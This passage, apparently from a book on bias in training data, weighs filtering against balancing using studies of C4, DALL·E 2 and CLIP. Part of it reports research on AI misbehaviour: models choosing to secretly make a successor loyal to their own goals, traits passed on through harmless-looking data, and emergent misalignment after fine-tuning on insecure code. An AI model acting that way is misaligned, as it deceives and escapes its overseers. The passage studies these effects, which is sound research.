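Filtering has worked less well against toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn these only from a small set of documents, whereas a general tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

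Stereotypes are also hard to filter out, because harmless documents can together produce a biased association. Suppose a collection mentions women and men equally often, but has 900 sentences about female nurses and 100 about male nurses, all accurate and friendly. A filter that checks each sentence separately would find nothing harmful to remove, even though the sentences together link nursing with women. Filtering can work when individual sentences express the bias, as it did when Hu and colleagues removed hostile sentences about "them" from political tweets.

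In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a widely used collection of 365 million web documents. They counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned each of two ethnic groups. For "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A model pretrained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arabs, though they did not show that the wording caused this preference. The gap in wording was 4.5 percentage points in C4's *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. A developer could therefore narrow this gap by choosing sources, but each source has its own slants, and Dodge and colleagues think it would be very hard to control many biases at once this way.

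The closest large-scale test of removing a group's bad reputation concerns AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) suspected that stories about treacherous machines teach a language model how an AI assistant is likely to behave. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems faced serious temptations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

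The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to its own goals. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
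| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and their effect persisted after fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fine-tuned models made bad choices 34% of the time if their pretraining was ordinary and 9% of the time if it included the good examples.

A model that guessed would choose badly 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text was closer to guessing than to consistently choosing badly. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The best remedy here replaces one reputation with its opposite rather than removing the association. That may be what a developer wants for an AI assistant, but filling a training set with praise for one ethnic group would give a model a new false association.

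### How a filter can create a bias

A filter may have a higher error rate for one group than another. Suppose a training set has a million documents about group A and 100,000 about group B, and 5% of each are negative. A filter removes 90% of the negative documents about both groups. It also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents about A and 10% of those about B, perhaps because it misclassifies B's slang as abuse.

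| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative documents before filtering | 50,000 of 1,000,000 (5%) | 5,000 of 100,000 (5%) |
| Negative documents after filtering | 5,000 of 945,500 (0.53%) | 500 of 86,000 (0.58%) |

The filter has removed most of the negative text, but it has also created a small association between B and negative descriptions. A now has 11 times as many documents as B, up from 10 times, so shrinkage and unfinished learning could create a slightly larger false association.

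More generally, if a filter removes a share c of a group's negative documents and a share f of its harmless ones, it multiplies the odds that a document about the group is negative by

(1 − c) / (1 − f).

When c is the same for both groups, the odds for B end up (1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.10) = 1.1 times the odds for A. This ratio doesn't depend on how many negative documents the filter catches. A better filter shrinks the gap in percentage points only because it brings both shares closer to zero.

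The crude filter used to build C4 deleted every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues restored the deleted documents and used a program trained on 60 million tweets to guess the dialect of each. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Many of the deletions had nothing to do with obscenity. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

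Suppose a filter wrongly deleted harmless documents about A and B at the rates in the dialect figures, and caught only half of the negative documents. The negative shares would then be 2.7% for A and 4.3% for B, and A would have 16 times as many documents. Filtering would have created a false association of 1.6 percentage points in data that had none. But the dialect figures are based on who seems to have written a document, not whom it is about, and they include documents that the filter was right to delete. African American English also made up only about 0.11% of the documents before the blocklist and 0.07% afterwards, so most of its scarcity had other causes.

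Filtering training data can strengthen a bias in the trained model. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training set for its image generator DALL·E 2. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two models trained with the same settings, one on filtered pictures and one on unfiltered pictures. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original pictures showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

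The drops in the caption counts seem too small to explain such a change. If women had made up 20% of the chief executives in the original pictures, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would have reduced the women's share only to 18.6%. Either the filters removed an unusually large share of the women in business settings, or the model amplified the shift.

To correct the problem, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had made scarcer. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, then weighted each remaining picture by

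P(unfiltered given the picture) / P(filtered given the picture).

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Weighting reduced the changes in the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to about 1%, and made the model's pictures much more like those of a model trained on the unfiltered set. It was meant to restore the original proportions, so any bias in the unfiltered pictures remained.

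For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to avoid losing so many pictures of women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in the new model's pictures tended to be white, young and *female* when the prompt didn't specify. To address this, the company had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts to describe more varied people, without changing the training data again.

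### Different filters remove different people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web pages. They used a database of 10.8 million people to identify those named in five samples of about 100,000 English documents, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives results for four of the filters.

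| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the classifier removed women at higher rates, but they removed so little that the overall balance hardly changed. The word list lowered the number of Western women per Western man by about 2%, while the Reddit-based filter, which is meant to select well-written pages, raised it by 21%. A developer who checked only the filters meant to remove harmful text would have missed the largest change.

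Quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% and 69%, respectively. In both cases, harmful sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before.

Removing more mentions of one group than another is also not always a mistake. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Removing those pages could weaken a link between women and sex in the original text, but it also reduces how often women are mentioned. The counts don't show which effect matters more for a trained model.

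### What a content filter misses

Filtering out objectionable content doesn't always stop a model from learning bad behavior, because a model can learn it from text that looks harmless. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, lists of numbers transmitted harmful tendencies as well as the owl preference described earlier. A model trained on numbers written by a badly behaved model sometimes gave violent or criminal advice, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister meanings, such as 666.

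The explanation is partly mathematical. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models start from the same weights and one is trained to imitate the other's outputs, a small enough training step cannot move it away from the other's behaviour in general. This holds whatever the outputs are about, so inspecting their content cannot rule out a transfer.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) later found that the effect is fragile, and traced most of it to the few places where models with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Developers can also avoid the known risk by generating data with a model unrelated to the one they are training. A model could presumably pass on a stereotype the same way it passes on a liking for owls, but these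 experiments didn't test that.

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Similar flawed code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a security class, so a filter that examined only the code could not have distinguished the harmful data from the harmless data.

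Tice and colleagues cite later research that found the same spread in more realistic training. Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI did not protect their own models against it. These results concern a model's general conduct, not its associations with social groups, but they show why developers can't judge a document's effect from its subject alone.

One alternative is to predict how data will affect a model and filter it accordingly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this on 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed content moderation. Fine-tuning on them made four models behave somewhat worse on a multiple-choice test. Filtering by forecast led to the smallest increase in bad behaviour for all four, although an ordinary classifier did equally well for one. Deleting a random half of the conversations was the worst option for three of the four, so the benefit did not come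 simply from having less data. In a more realistic test of GPT-4.1, bad behaviour rose by 0.09 with forecast filtering and 0.13 without any filter, but this difference is too small to be conclusive.

### The case for keeping some bad text

Filtering might even make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion weights on clean web text and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so any difference had to come from the 4chan text. Models trained on more of it were more toxic at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other ideas.

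That made the toxicity easier to suppress with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen idea as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the model's error in predicting ordinary text in brackets.

| | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
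| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so comparing them at the same steering strength is slightly unfair. But the 4chan model was still less toxic at a similar error. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 and an error of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 and an error of 2.88. Fine-tuning on another AI model's ratings of answers also left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean model, at 27.5 compared with 38.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed almost no benefit. When 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data, steering became less effective again.

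Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, a model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than one trained on ordinary text. But Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions more easily than unfiltered models did.

The argument for keeping bad text therefore depends on what the text teaches and what happens after pretraining. It is weakest for models used without further training, since Li and colleagues' 4chan models were more toxic before that training. Reducing toxicity also does not necessarily remove false associations, because a model could become politer about every group and still link one of them with crime.

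Filtering can also reduce general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that language models can do best when their training data is not filtered.

### What balancing can fix

Balancing removes the false association that shrinkage creates. If group B in the 1976 data had 26 acts, 18 of them good, as group A did, the rule of succession would give both groups an estimate of 67.9%. Both estimates would still be slightly too low, by the same amount.

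The same thing happens if the learner counts each of B's 13 acts twice. But if B's members happened to behave unusually badly in those 13 acts, repeating the acts only makes the learner more confident in a wrong answer. Research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also found that repetition had diminishing returns after language models had read the same text about four times. To match a group with ten times as many documents, a developer would have to use each of the smaller group's documents ten times or delete 90% of the larger group's.

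Making the labels equally common also stops yes-or-no decisions from turning weaker evidence about one group into a false association, and training no longer favors a shortcut once it stops predicting the label. But developers often don't know which shortcuts their data contain, so Fazla and Hashemi designed a way to choose better-balanced examples without that information. They first train a network to rely on the features that are easiest to learn, which usually means the shortcut. They then train a second network, giving little weight to what the first has already learned, so that the second has to learn the proper feature. Comparing the two shows which examples fit the shortcut and which don't. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Training on the selected 10% of the pictures raised accuracy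 on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

### Where balancing falls short

Balancing the labels between groups does not remove the hidden correlates described earlier, such as children in pictures of cooking. A developer could label and balance those too, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes make 1,024 combinations, many of which would have few or no examples.

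Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot fully succeed for language data. If "great" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, one can add unfavourable reviews containing "great" until the word alone predicts nothing. But a powerful model will then use pairs of words such as "not great" and, once those are balanced, longer phrases. Eventually, balancing begins to remove the meaning that the model is supposed to learn. This argument applies to balancing everything, not to balancing a few attributes, such as gender and race, that matter for a particular decision.

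Balancing the training data so that an outcome is equally common in every group can make a model less accurate when the real rates differ. Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 5% of group B, and a positive test result is nine times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. Someone who tests positive then has a 50% chance of having the disease if they are in A and a 32% chance if they are in B. A program trained on data in which half of each group is ill would estimate 90% for both. It would treat the groups alike but overestimate the risk in both, and by more in B. The developer can correct the probabilities afterwards, but only by putting the real rates back in.

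Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy either, because one group may be harder for a network to learn about. Bell and Sagun therefore recommend testing the trained model on each group and collecting more examples of the groups it does badly on. This can mean deliberately making the groups unequal in size, as when extra photographs of Black faces narrowed a gap in how accurately ages were guessed.

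*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin et al., 2024) reports the most thorough test of balancing on web data. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers reweighted the training data to make groups such as men and women equally common and to remove links between the groups and attributes such as occupations. Fine-tuning on the balanced data quickly corrected the model's general preference for one gender, but it was less effective against associations between gender and occupation, even though the reweighting was partly designed to remove them. Balancing also tended to make the model better at classifying pictures, but sometimes made it worse at finding the right picture for a caption.

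### Matching the remedy to the cause

Filtering and balancing change the training data, so neither can prevent a bias that forms after training. Wu and colleagues argue that removing documents would not have helped in their hiring game, because no earlier text had described the invented groups. The table lists the main mechanisms and what developers can do about each.

| Mechanism | Does filtering help? | Does balancing help? | What else can help |
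|---|---|---|---|
| Associations already in the text | If individual sentences express them | Partly | Adding counterexamples; fine-tuning |
| Shrinkage or unfinished learning about a smaller group | No, and it can make the group smaller | Yes | More examples of the group; longer training |
| Word frequency distorting embedding scores | No, and it can shift the scores | If it equalises the frequencies of the words compared | Scores based on counts |
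| Turning probabilities into decisions | No | Yes, if the labels are equally common | A different threshold; reporting probabilities |
| Coincidences and weak clues | No | No, if it means discarding examples | More data; removing overweighted clues |
| Spurious features | If it keeps enough exceptions | Yes, for features that someone has identified | Training a second network to avoid the shortcut |
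| One group being harder to learn about | No | Only partly | Testing each group; extra examples where accuracy is low |
| Hidden correlates of a group | Rarely | No, unless someone labels them too | Comparing predictions by group; letting the model use group membership |
| A network's initial preference for one class | No | No | Well-tuned training; a different network design |
| Preferences formed from a prompt | No | Only balancing the prompt itself | Comparing rates outside the model |
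| Too little exploration | No | No | Rewarding varied choices |
| Traits carried by another model's output | Not if it judges content alone | No | Using an unrelated model to write the data |
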